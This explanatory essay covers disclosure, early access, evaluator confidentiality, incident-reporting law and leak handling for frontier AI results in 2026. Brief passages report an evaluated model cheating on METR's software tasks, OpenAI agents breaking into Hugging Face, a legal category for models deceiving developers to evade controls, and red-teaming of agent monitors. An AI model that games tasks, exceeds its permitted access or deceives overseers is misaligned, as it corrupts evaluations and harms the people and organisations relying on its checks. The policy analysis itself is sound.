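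On 24 June Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company's next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for a limited release, The Information reported. The request came from the White House's cyber security and science policy offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 organisations got access on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", and Amazon's cloud service was one way to get it.

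OpenAI and the White House described this arrangement differently. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, customers needed government clearance. When the limits ended in July, a White House official told Axios that the administration had given no "green light", because OpenAI didn't need one (*Scoop*, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate. No law made OpenAI wait, but a lab that had just seen the government shut off Fable 5 was unlikely to refuse.

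OpenAI called the limits temporary and did not want government-controlled access to become normal. It set the general launch for 9 July, 13 days after the partners got access, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name the partners or say what kinds of organisations they were. Officials who approve customers one at a time also decide which companies get ahead of their competitors, and without a list outsiders cannot check whether security was the only reason for the choices.

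### What listed partners gained

Three staged releases in 2026 gave some companies access to a model that others could not have.

| Model | First recipients | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google | A safeguarded model of the same class nine weeks later |
| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 unnamed organisations | General launch 13 days later |
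| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Approved security customers, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks | Planned for the rest of OpenAI's Daybreak Red programme |

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to find and fix security flaws. It wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities (55%), compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI started with a small number of customers because the model could make attacks much worse in the wrong hands.

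OpenAI published those scores on the day it announced the release, so after that the first customers knew little more about them than investors did. But the customers then learned how well the model worked on their own systems, which wasn't public. An engineer at Cisco might discover that the model could replace a competitor's product and bet against that competitor's stock. Under O'Hagan, that would probably be fraud against Cisco, and perhaps against OpenAI too. No public evidence shows that anyone at a partner traded this way. Share prices wouldn't help much to detect it, because GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November, during a market rout.

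The commercial advantage is easier to see, since a security company that gets the strongest flaw-finding model before smaller rivals can find more problems in its customers' systems and will presumably tell new customers so. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricted access gives defenders useful time, but points out that it goes to companies that can afford the contracts. The volunteers who maintain the open-source code those companies' products rely on don't have such budgets. This is a fair complaint, although Mozilla, which belongs to a non-profit foundation, was among the first users, and OpenAI has used its models to find and patch hundreds of flaws in Linux. Small projects that nobody at a lab has thought of are probably worst off.

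Amazon's position in June was the most complicated. Its researchers wrote the report that led the government to shut off Fable 5, and two weeks later its cloud service was selling access to Fable 5's main competitor. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models, so it lost business from the shutdown too, and nothing public suggests that the researchers had sales in mind. Still, a government that relies on a partner's finding should know what the partner sells.

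### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Security researchers worked out terms for early disclosure long before AI labs needed them. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. The two agree on a release date for the fix, and the finder can publish the technical details afterwards. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes once a deadline passes.

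People who find a software flaw customarily give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws, made this deadline well known from 2014. The team cuts it to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and normally waits another 30 days after a timely fix so that people can install it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 45 days. These numbers have little theory behind them, but a fixed deadline is meant to stop the maker from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

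With AI, 90 days can seem both too short and too long. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla began issuing fixes soon after it got the reports. A maker with less staff would struggle to make 81 urgent repairs at once. But each week of delay gives attackers with similar models a chance to find the same flaws. If that chance is 1% a week for any one flaw, it comes to about 12% over 13 weeks, which a careful maker might accept. With 81 flaws, though, attackers would almost certainly find at least one, assuming the discoveries are independent. At 5% a week, the chance that attackers find any one flaw within 13 weeks is 49%. The higher rate is plausible, because weaker models could also find the flaws in the Fable 5 report.

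In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw to a vendor, which company's product was affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire. It doesn't describe the flaw, so users can plan for the fix and attackers learn little. But investors learn that a named company has an unfixed problem without knowing how bad it is, which would matter more if AI reports arrived in large numbers.

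PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, so an enormous number of site owners must install any fix its developers write. Security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and the developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had already leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attacks.

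Telling large hosting companies in advance would protect many sites on the first day, but more people could then leak the flaw. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that somebody leaks is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. So whoever finds a flaw should probably tell very few people until the fix is ready, then tell the large hosting companies only a day or two before release.

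When a result reveals a weakness in a cipher, there may be nobody to notify before publication. In early November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA encryption with 1024-bit keys. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). No company can patch this for everyone, so the owners of old devices have to replace their keys, which isn't possible on some devices. The US standards agency NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with such keys by the end of 2013, so another 90 days would have made little difference to anyone still using them. In a case like this it makes sense to publish the conclusion early and hold back the method, because the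 conclusion alone gives owners a reason to act, but attackers can also use it to decide where to point their own models.

### Reporters under embargo

Journalists get the shortest notice and are bound by the weakest terms. A briefing the day before a launch, like OpenAI's for Astra, gives reporters time to read the system card and call an outside expert. The embargo is only a promise, and a reporter who breaks it mainly risks being left out of the next briefing.

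Trading on embargoed information can be a crime. In the 1980s R. Foster Winans, who wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column that often moved share prices, told two brokers what upcoming columns would say, and they made about $690,000 by trading on the tips. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1987, unanimously on mail and wire fraud and by a four-to-four split on securities fraud.

The Labor Department used to lock reporters in a room while they read economic data before its release, which isn't practical for a company launch. A lab could instead brief reporters after the New York market closes and publish before it opens the next morning, so that nobody can trade on the result in the main session before it is public.

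### What evaluators may publish

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on labs for early access to their models. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) explained that, by informal understanding, the staff checked only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

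The edits that METR has described are small. In its review of OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, METR (2025) removed a comparison with an earlier draft of a paper because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts to its GPT-5 report: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI six days before the launch. None of these cuts seems sinister. But even an unused veto can influence a report if the evaluator writes with the reviewer in mind, and a list of edits would not show that influence.

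METR got better terms for the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their strongest internal models, but none of them could veto the public report, and they saw a near-final draft only a week before publication. The report acknowledges, however, that the companies could have private details removed, and that METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that weren't central and that it couldn't firmly support, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

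The weakest term allowed a company to withdraw from the study without METR announcing it. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company could withdraw after reading it, before approving the use of its private information. A company could therefore have left because its report was bad, and the public would have seen a study of only the companies that remained.

Evaluators sometimes disagree with a lab in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published this review on 8 May with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic evidently took the criticism seriously, but investors and officials who read only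 the February report spent about two months or more with an argument that METR found inadequate.

An evaluator can avoid all these terms by waiting until a model is public. Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR produced three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek or the Qwen series. METR could publish what it liked about these models, but its findings came too late to affect their release.

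Early access is of limited use if it is too short. METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had trouble scoring the tests. It tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three reliable, so a leak of only the highest figure could have misled traders.

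METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit leaks. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This also limits insider trading, since a colleague who doesn't know that a model exists can't bet on its release.

Outsiders know less about the terms on which government institutes work. In 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before and after release. The full terms of those agreements and of the British testing arrangements are not public, so it is unclear who could delay or veto a report. Even without a veto, a lab has influence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute first, and whatever the reason, an institute that wants access to a lab's next model has to consider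 how the lab will react to its report on the current one.

### What labs must report, and when

Some recipients learn of results early because the law requires it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law of this kind. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice sets out how the most advanced labs can comply with the AI Act, and signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their models.

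| Rule | What the lab reports | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of a new model's abilities and risk assessments | Before or at release | The public |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from models in internal use | Every three months by default | State emergency office |
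| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State financial regulator |
| EU code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| EU code | Full safety report on a new model | Normally by release | AI Office |

Brookings' summary of the law gives the California deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the 72-hour rule. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them. Three days is short for an investigation, but the report can be brief. IRMI says it needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the lab was using the model internally.

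The definitions matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

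Nobody reported injuries when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so only the last item could apply, and lawyers could argue over whether it does. The EU code would probably treat the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due in five days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

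Most of what labs report stays confidential. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, and labs submit their internal-use summaries confidentially. From 2027 the state's emergency office must publish a yearly anonymised account of incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The EU code asks labs to publish summaries of their safety reports, with sensitive parts removed, where this helps reduce risk.

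Confidentiality makes sense for a flaw that others could exploit, and labs will report more candidly if they don't expect their reports to end up in the news. But confidential reports also give state officials market-sensitive information. The STOCK Act and the Eddie Murphy rule cover federal employees, not officials in California or New York, so ordinary fraud laws and state ethics rules would have to keep those officials from trading on an incident at Anthropic. And since the yearly summary is anonymous, investors may never learn which lab had the incident.

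### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need people inside a lab who can talk to them freely. Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

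OpenAI says the fired employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the breach (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public post on 9 October, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also denies abandoning its safety commitments (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

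The researchers replied in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak reports being told in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection, and described removing sensitive details from documents before sharing them and keeping senior people informed. OpenAI told Wang that the problem was access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had granted the access for recruiting, that its IT staff failed to remove it when asked, and that Wang opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a September news story about Astra.

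OpenAI has not published the rules it believes the researchers broke or the information involved, and privacy may prevent it from doing so. The researchers' version rests on their own word. Wang's case has no obvious connection with outside evaluators, which makes it harder to see a single motive behind all three dismissals. The letter concedes that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Whether that supports the researchers or OpenAI depends on whether the researchers had been told the limits and exceeded them anyway, which an outsider can't determine without the written instructions.

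Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who had to call METR the following week had good reason to say less. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR. That had not happened by 22 October, when METR published another report on OpenAI, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. This would take the company little effort and would protect it too, since it could point to the rule if somebody broke one.

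### Who may speak when the lab says no

Whistleblower law covers only some disclosures of unpublished results. SB 53 bars labs from punishing safety staff, or using contracts to silence them, when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so it would give little help to a researcher who gave METR more than the lab had authorised. METR's own staff aren't covered either, because they don't work for the lab. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises labs that they may need to revise their employment agreements and internal reporting channels.

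New York's legislators took whistleblower protection out of the RAISE Act before it passed, and neither state requires outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Federal securities law fills part of the gap, because an SEC rule stops companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. An OpenAI employee could therefore tell the SEC that the company had misled investors about a model. But if the company had only kept quiet about a dangerous finding, it might not have broken any securities law.

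European rules go further. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act to the authorities. It also covers public disclosure in limited cases, for example if the authorities have failed to act within about three months or the danger is imminent.

The case for confidentiality is strongest when a result would help an attacker, and much weaker for a conclusion about whether a model is safe to release. Publishing a working exploit can do great harm before anyone responds, whereas publishing "we advised against this launch" mostly harms the lab's reputation and perhaps its share price. Current contracts and laws seldom make this distinction. OpenAI's agreement with METR came close in practice, since reviewers were meant to remove secrets and leave conclusions alone, but that was an informal understanding, while the contract included a right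 to block publication.

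## What should happen when a result leaks or a rumour spreads?

A confidentiality agreement does little once a result has leaked. The lab has to decide quickly whether to confirm it, usually without knowing who saw it or when. Statistical agencies and governments have made more mistakes with leaks than AI labs have.

### Results that got out early

| Case | Cause | Head start | Price move | Response |
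|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, 26 March 2026 | Website files open to anyone | 12 days before the announcement | Not measured; Anthropic was private | Closed the store, confirmed the model |
| UK budget forecast, 26 November 2025 | Guessable web address | About an hour before the budget speech | Pound and government bonds swung briefly | Withdrew the file; chair resigned |
| US inflation data, 15 May 2024 | Staff loaded some files early | About 30 minutes | No clear move | Admitted the error |
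| US payroll revision, 21 August 2024 | Late web page; staff gave the figure by phone | Up to about half an hour | No clear move | Review of procedures |
| US jobs report, 1 June 2018 | Hint by the President | 69 minutes | Bond yields and the dollar rose slightly | White House defended the post |
| US jobs report, January 2026 | Graphic posted by the President | About 12 hours | Not measured | White House said it would review its procedures |

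Anthropic's website system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them from the server. One was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, with headings and a publication date. According to the draft, the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and Anthropic planned to give defenders access first.

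Anthropic closed the store holding the draft after Fortune called, and blamed "human error". *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the same night that the company had also confirmed it was testing a new model, which it called "a step change". The formal announcement came on 7 April (dig.watch, *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*). Confirming the model's existence early was sensible, since two outside researchers had already read the draft and a denial would have been disproved within hours. Nobody has said publicly how long the store was open before Fortune found it. Anyone who came across the draft earlier could have bet against listed security companies, and no event study has looked for such trades.

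The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes its economic forecast when the Chancellor finishes the budget speech. In November 2025 its web developer uploaded the file shortly before the speech, at an address that differed from the previous forecast's only in the month. People had been trying that address since about 5 a.m. One of them first opened the file at 11:35, Reuters was reporting its contents within minutes, and the Chancellor began speaking about an hour later. The OBR withdrew the file once it noticed, but by then this mostly disadvantaged people who hadn't saved a copy. Its inquiry found that a website plug-in had bypassed the protection on the file, and that somebody had also opened the March 2025 forecast early. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned.

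In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics released some data too early and, separately, gave a few professionals information that nobody else had. In May it loaded some inflation files half an hour early. In August it was late posting a revision that cut its count of jobs by 818,000, and several banks got the number by phoning the bureau while the public waited. Earlier that year, one of its economists had emailed about 50 data users an explanation of a puzzling rent figure. The staff who answered the calls and sent the email probably meant well.

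Before the June 2018 jobs report, President Trump, who had seen the figures, posted only that he was looking forward to them. Traders guessed correctly that the figures were good. If he had posted the same sentence before every report, traders would have learned nothing from it.

### The encryption rumour

The rumour of late November 2026 started without a leaked document. Over the weekend of 28–29 November, Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, shared a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts. The page referred to a statement that "has not been published yet". Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) describes the speculation that followed. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague posts by lab employees and researchers who said they had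 seen the findings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the labs held "one or more bombshells", according to Semblen's *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade*, a digest of the coverage.

In the version that spread, an AI lab had cracked RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online banking. Elon Musk wrote that he had "heard this from a few people". On Monday 30 November, Germany's cyber security agency said its experts were reviewing the claim. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that no lab had made the claim publicly and that experts were sceptical. Tangermann's headline wrongly reported that the agency had warned that RSA "May Have Been Cracked".

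Anthropic said nothing about the rumour until that evening, when it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found an algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster in theory, but only on a quantum computer and at key sizes far larger than those in use. The review group called the scale of the attack "galactic", meaning far too large to be practical, although it expected improvements.

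Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, says Anthropic postponed the lattice papers twice while the rumours grew (Basis Desk, *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says*, 2026). If so, Anthropic had a chance to end the speculation sooner, though the reviewers may have needed the time.

By Tuesday the rumour looked false. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called the affair a "nothing burger". Then on Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that posed "a significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters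 could not reconcile the two texts. They may be compatible, since some of the secrets the NSA protects must stay safe for decades. Neither text specified which encryption was affected.

On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that both had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods. So the rumour was right that labs had found something in current encryption, but there is still no public evidence for its most frightening detail, a working attack on RSA-2048.

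### What moved

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay on the training delay. Tangermann attributes the rise to investors who believed the RSA rumour, but the shares held their gains on Tuesday morning, after the papers had turned out to be mild. A rise caused by the rumour should have faded then, so the essay or something else probably explains a good part of it.

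The evidence for bitcoin is stronger. Bitcoin authorises payments with elliptic-curve cryptography, not RSA, and its price was still near $59,600 at Tuesday's close, after four days of rumour. On Wednesday night Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". When asked what was affected, he told people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves. When asked whether RSA-2048 had been cracked, he replied "There are things worse than that", and later deleted the post.

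*Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to near $50,900 by Thursday morning. Cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, roughly a tenth of their total value. Torpey also points to other pressures. Traders were taking in the government's warnings, four bitcoin wallets untouched since around 2010 had moved coins, and brokers closed more than $2 billion of bets made with borrowed money, which forced further selling.

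Prince softened the message at about 2 a.m., writing "We're not doomed", but bitcoin kept falling for the rest of the week. The labs' statement on Saturday lifted it from about $43,300 to near $44,700 within three minutes, but by mid-afternoon it was back near $43,200, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). About half of the fall since Tuesday came after Thursday morning's low, while nobody who knew would say whether elliptic curves were affected.

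Outside experts disagreed about what the NSA's advice meant. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption code, took it as a sign that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer, objected that the NSA had dropped one of those curves from its list years earlier. The labs have not settled the argument.

### Saying "no comment" every time

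"No comment" hides a secret only if the lab also says it when there is nothing to hide. For example, if 10 of every 100 rumours about a lab are true, and it declines to comment on those 10 but denies the other 90, each "no comment" confirms a rumour.

| What the lab does with the 90 false rumours | Total "no comments" | Chance that a "no comment" rumour is true |
|---|---|---|
| Never comments | 100 | 10% |
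| Denies 72 of them | 28 | 36% |
| Denies all of them | 10 | 100% |

If a lab denies every false story, people can infer that the stories it won't discuss are true. It can avoid this by giving the same answer to true and false stories, as the CIA does when it says that it can neither confirm nor deny that a record exists.

A lab that stays silent consistently must let a silly rumour knock 10% off a company's shares even when one sentence would stop it. It also has to get everyone it briefs to stay silent too. Anthropic kept quiet on the weekend of the rumour, but its engineer's link, the review group's placeholder page and later Prince's posts all gave out information.

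The same logic applies to partial reassurance. The joint statement cleared the new post-quantum standards by name but did not mention elliptic curves, so a worried bitcoin owner could reasonably suspect that the omission was significant. If elliptic curves were also unaffected, saying so would have helped bitcoin owners, but it would also have helped attackers work out where else to look.

A lab can reasonably make it a rule to confirm leaked documents that are genuine and already public, and to say "no comment" to everything else. Anthropic's responses in March and November both fit that rule, though it may not have had one.

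### Confirming, denying and publishing early

A denial ends a false rumour fastest, but the person who issues it has to know everything the lab knows. On 29 November Anthropic could truthfully have announced that its forthcoming papers did not affect RSA. But the company had almost certainly already found the other weaknesses, since the government referred to them three days later, and readers would have taken the announcement to mean that today's encryption was safe. Such half-truths can be expensive for a listed company, and one cost Alphabet $350 million.

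Publishing early works well when the result is nearly ready and harmless, such as a test score due in two days. The Chinese cryptographer Yu Yu advised labs in *Nature* that week to announce the existence of a practical attack on encryption but withhold the details. The December notices roughly followed that advice and still caused a panic. They might have caused less panic if they had said which systems needed replacing, though bitcoin might then have fallen faster.

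Some critics suspect that labs gain from the confusion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a *New York Times* essay in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci stresses that on 30 November Amodei called for regulation in the morning, Anthropic's shares then jumped, and a modest paper followed in the evening. Parekh is inclined to doubt that labs profit from such panics. The sequence doesn't show intent, and the government's part in deciding what to disclose could also explain the silence. But a lab that gains from a rumour has less reason to correct it quickly, and outsiders can't tell whether it is staying silent out of caution or because the rumour benefits it.

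The PHP flaws of October 2026 proved much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, is more worried that fewer people may believe the next warning, which may be as serious as it sounds.

### When the company has to speak

If the leak came from the company itself, it may not be able to say "no comment". Regulation FD's 24-hour limit applies once a senior official has let a material result slip to a fund manager. Weis's link would not have triggered it, because Weis is an engineer and the page held no result. A leak from an unsecured web store is harder to classify, because the company hasn't favoured any investors, but a page that few people know how to find isn't public. If the Mythos leak happened now that Anthropic is listed, the safest course would be to publish the main facts before trading opens the next day.

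US courts have been fairly lenient with companies over rumours they did not start. In 1975 Fluor, an engineering company, won a very large contract in South Africa and agreed to keep it quiet until 10 March. Rumours spread, the shares rose, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them shortly before the announcement. Investors who had sold before the news came out sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1981 that a company has no duty to correct rumours unless they can be attributed to it.

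Nasdaq advises its listed companies that a clear announcement may be necessary once rumours or unusual trading suggest that the news is out, even if the information came from someone else, and that denying a false rumour may sometimes be appropriate. A strict no-comment policy fits poorly with this guidance, though Anthropic could still defend one if the government had asked for silence on security grounds.

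### Halting trading

A listed company with important news can ask its exchange to stop trading until investors have had time to read it. On Nasdaq, the company tells the exchange's market surveillance staff what it is about to publish, and they decide whether to halt trading. If they do, a "news pending" notice stops trading in the share on every US exchange and through US dealers. After the company publishes, Nasdaq normally allows about half an hour for the news to spread, takes orders for a few minutes without executing them, and restarts trading with an auction that sets a single price.

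The procedure suits a company with a finished announcement. It would have worked badly for Anthropic on 30 November, because the rumour was circulating before the market opened and the papers came out after it closed. A halt would have stopped trading in the shares for a whole session, and many people would have taken the halt as confirmation of the rumour.

A trading halt also could not have protected the people who lost most. Bitcoin has no issuer to request a halt and no home exchange to grant one, and it trades around the clock worldwide. American exchanges can halt the listed funds that hold bitcoin, but that stops the funds' investors from selling while owners of the coins still can. Publishing at a weekend doesn't help either, as the three-minute jump on Saturday 5 December showed. Waiting for the New York close gives shareholders an evening to take in the news, but it doesn't help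 cryptocurrency owners.

A Nasdaq halt also doesn't bind exchanges in Frankfurt or Tokyo, although foreign exchanges often choose to match one. A lab can't request a halt in another company's shares. When a leaked result threatens IBM, IBM has no announcement to make, and the exchange would have to act on news about another company. A leaked result about encryption would affect nearly every bank.

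### Careless uploads and loose talk

Better web procedures would have prevented the Mythos leak, the OBR leak and the early release of the inflation files. Files should be private by default, have random names and stay off the public server until the release time. Somebody outside the organisation should try to open them beforehand. Apple revealed iPhone names through a site map in 2018, and Nolan notes that AI coding tools now make such files much easier to find. But these precautions can cause delays. The August 2024 figures were late to appear on the bureau's website, and some people got them by phone in the meantime. So an agency or lab that uploads at the last minute needs a second channel ready, such as a press release already loaded with a newswire.

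Web procedures would not have stopped a president's post, an engineer's link or a briefed executive answering questions at midnight. Fewer briefings, agreed wording and a ban on hints all help. A lab investigating a leak by a person must also avoid punishing someone who lawfully reported a danger.

A plan for either kind of leak should settle the following before anyone outside the lab sees the result.

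1. **A short statement, ready from the first briefing.** It should give the finding, what it affects and what people should do. The labs issued theirs three days after the government's warning and a week after the rumour began.
2. **One person who can release it at any hour.** Fortune's Mythos stories appeared at about 10:25 p.m., and the encryption rumour spread over a holiday weekend.
3. **A rule for when to speak.** For instance, the lab confirms authentic documents, publishes at once if the planned release is less than a day or two away, and otherwise doesn't comment. Immediate danger to the public overrides all of this.
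4. **The same words for everyone briefed.** Governments and partners should agree on one text, including an answer to "is my system affected?" The NSA's two notices and Prince's improvised replies show what happens without one.
5. **Access logs.** The OBR could establish when outsiders first opened its file because its server had recorded the requests. A lab should save such records before it closes the hole. Without them it may have to rely on luck, as USDA did with the cotton leak of 1905.
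6. **A stop on trading by staff and partners.** It should cover cryptocurrencies and prediction markets as well as shares, and start when the lab learns of the leak.
7. **A call to the exchange,** if the lab is listed and the statement is ready to go.

The third item is the hardest to follow under pressure. An executive watching a false rumour wipe out billions will want to deny it, and for that one rumour a denial would usually be right. But once the lab has denied false rumours, its silence about a later one will reveal that it is true.

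## How does publishing a result change what rival labs and governments do?

A lab that learns of a rival's result can hurry to match it, copy the method, or decide that it has time to be careful. Officials can restrict an AI model, run their own tests, or do nothing. Researchers have modelled the labs' choice since 2013, and their models can be compared with several cases from the autumn of 2026.

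### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $\mu$ sets how much capability matters. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and $\mu$, so when $\mu$ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners.
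- $s$ is a team's safety level, between 0 and 1. It is also the probability that the AI works if that team wins. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0.
- $e$ is enmity, between 0 and 1. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at $1-e$, so at $e=1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's best safety level depends on what the teams know about capabilities. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each picks $\mu/(en)$. A team that knows only its own capability $x$ picks $x/(en-e+1)$. If every team knows every capability, the leader picks $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second-place team. Safety is capped at 1.

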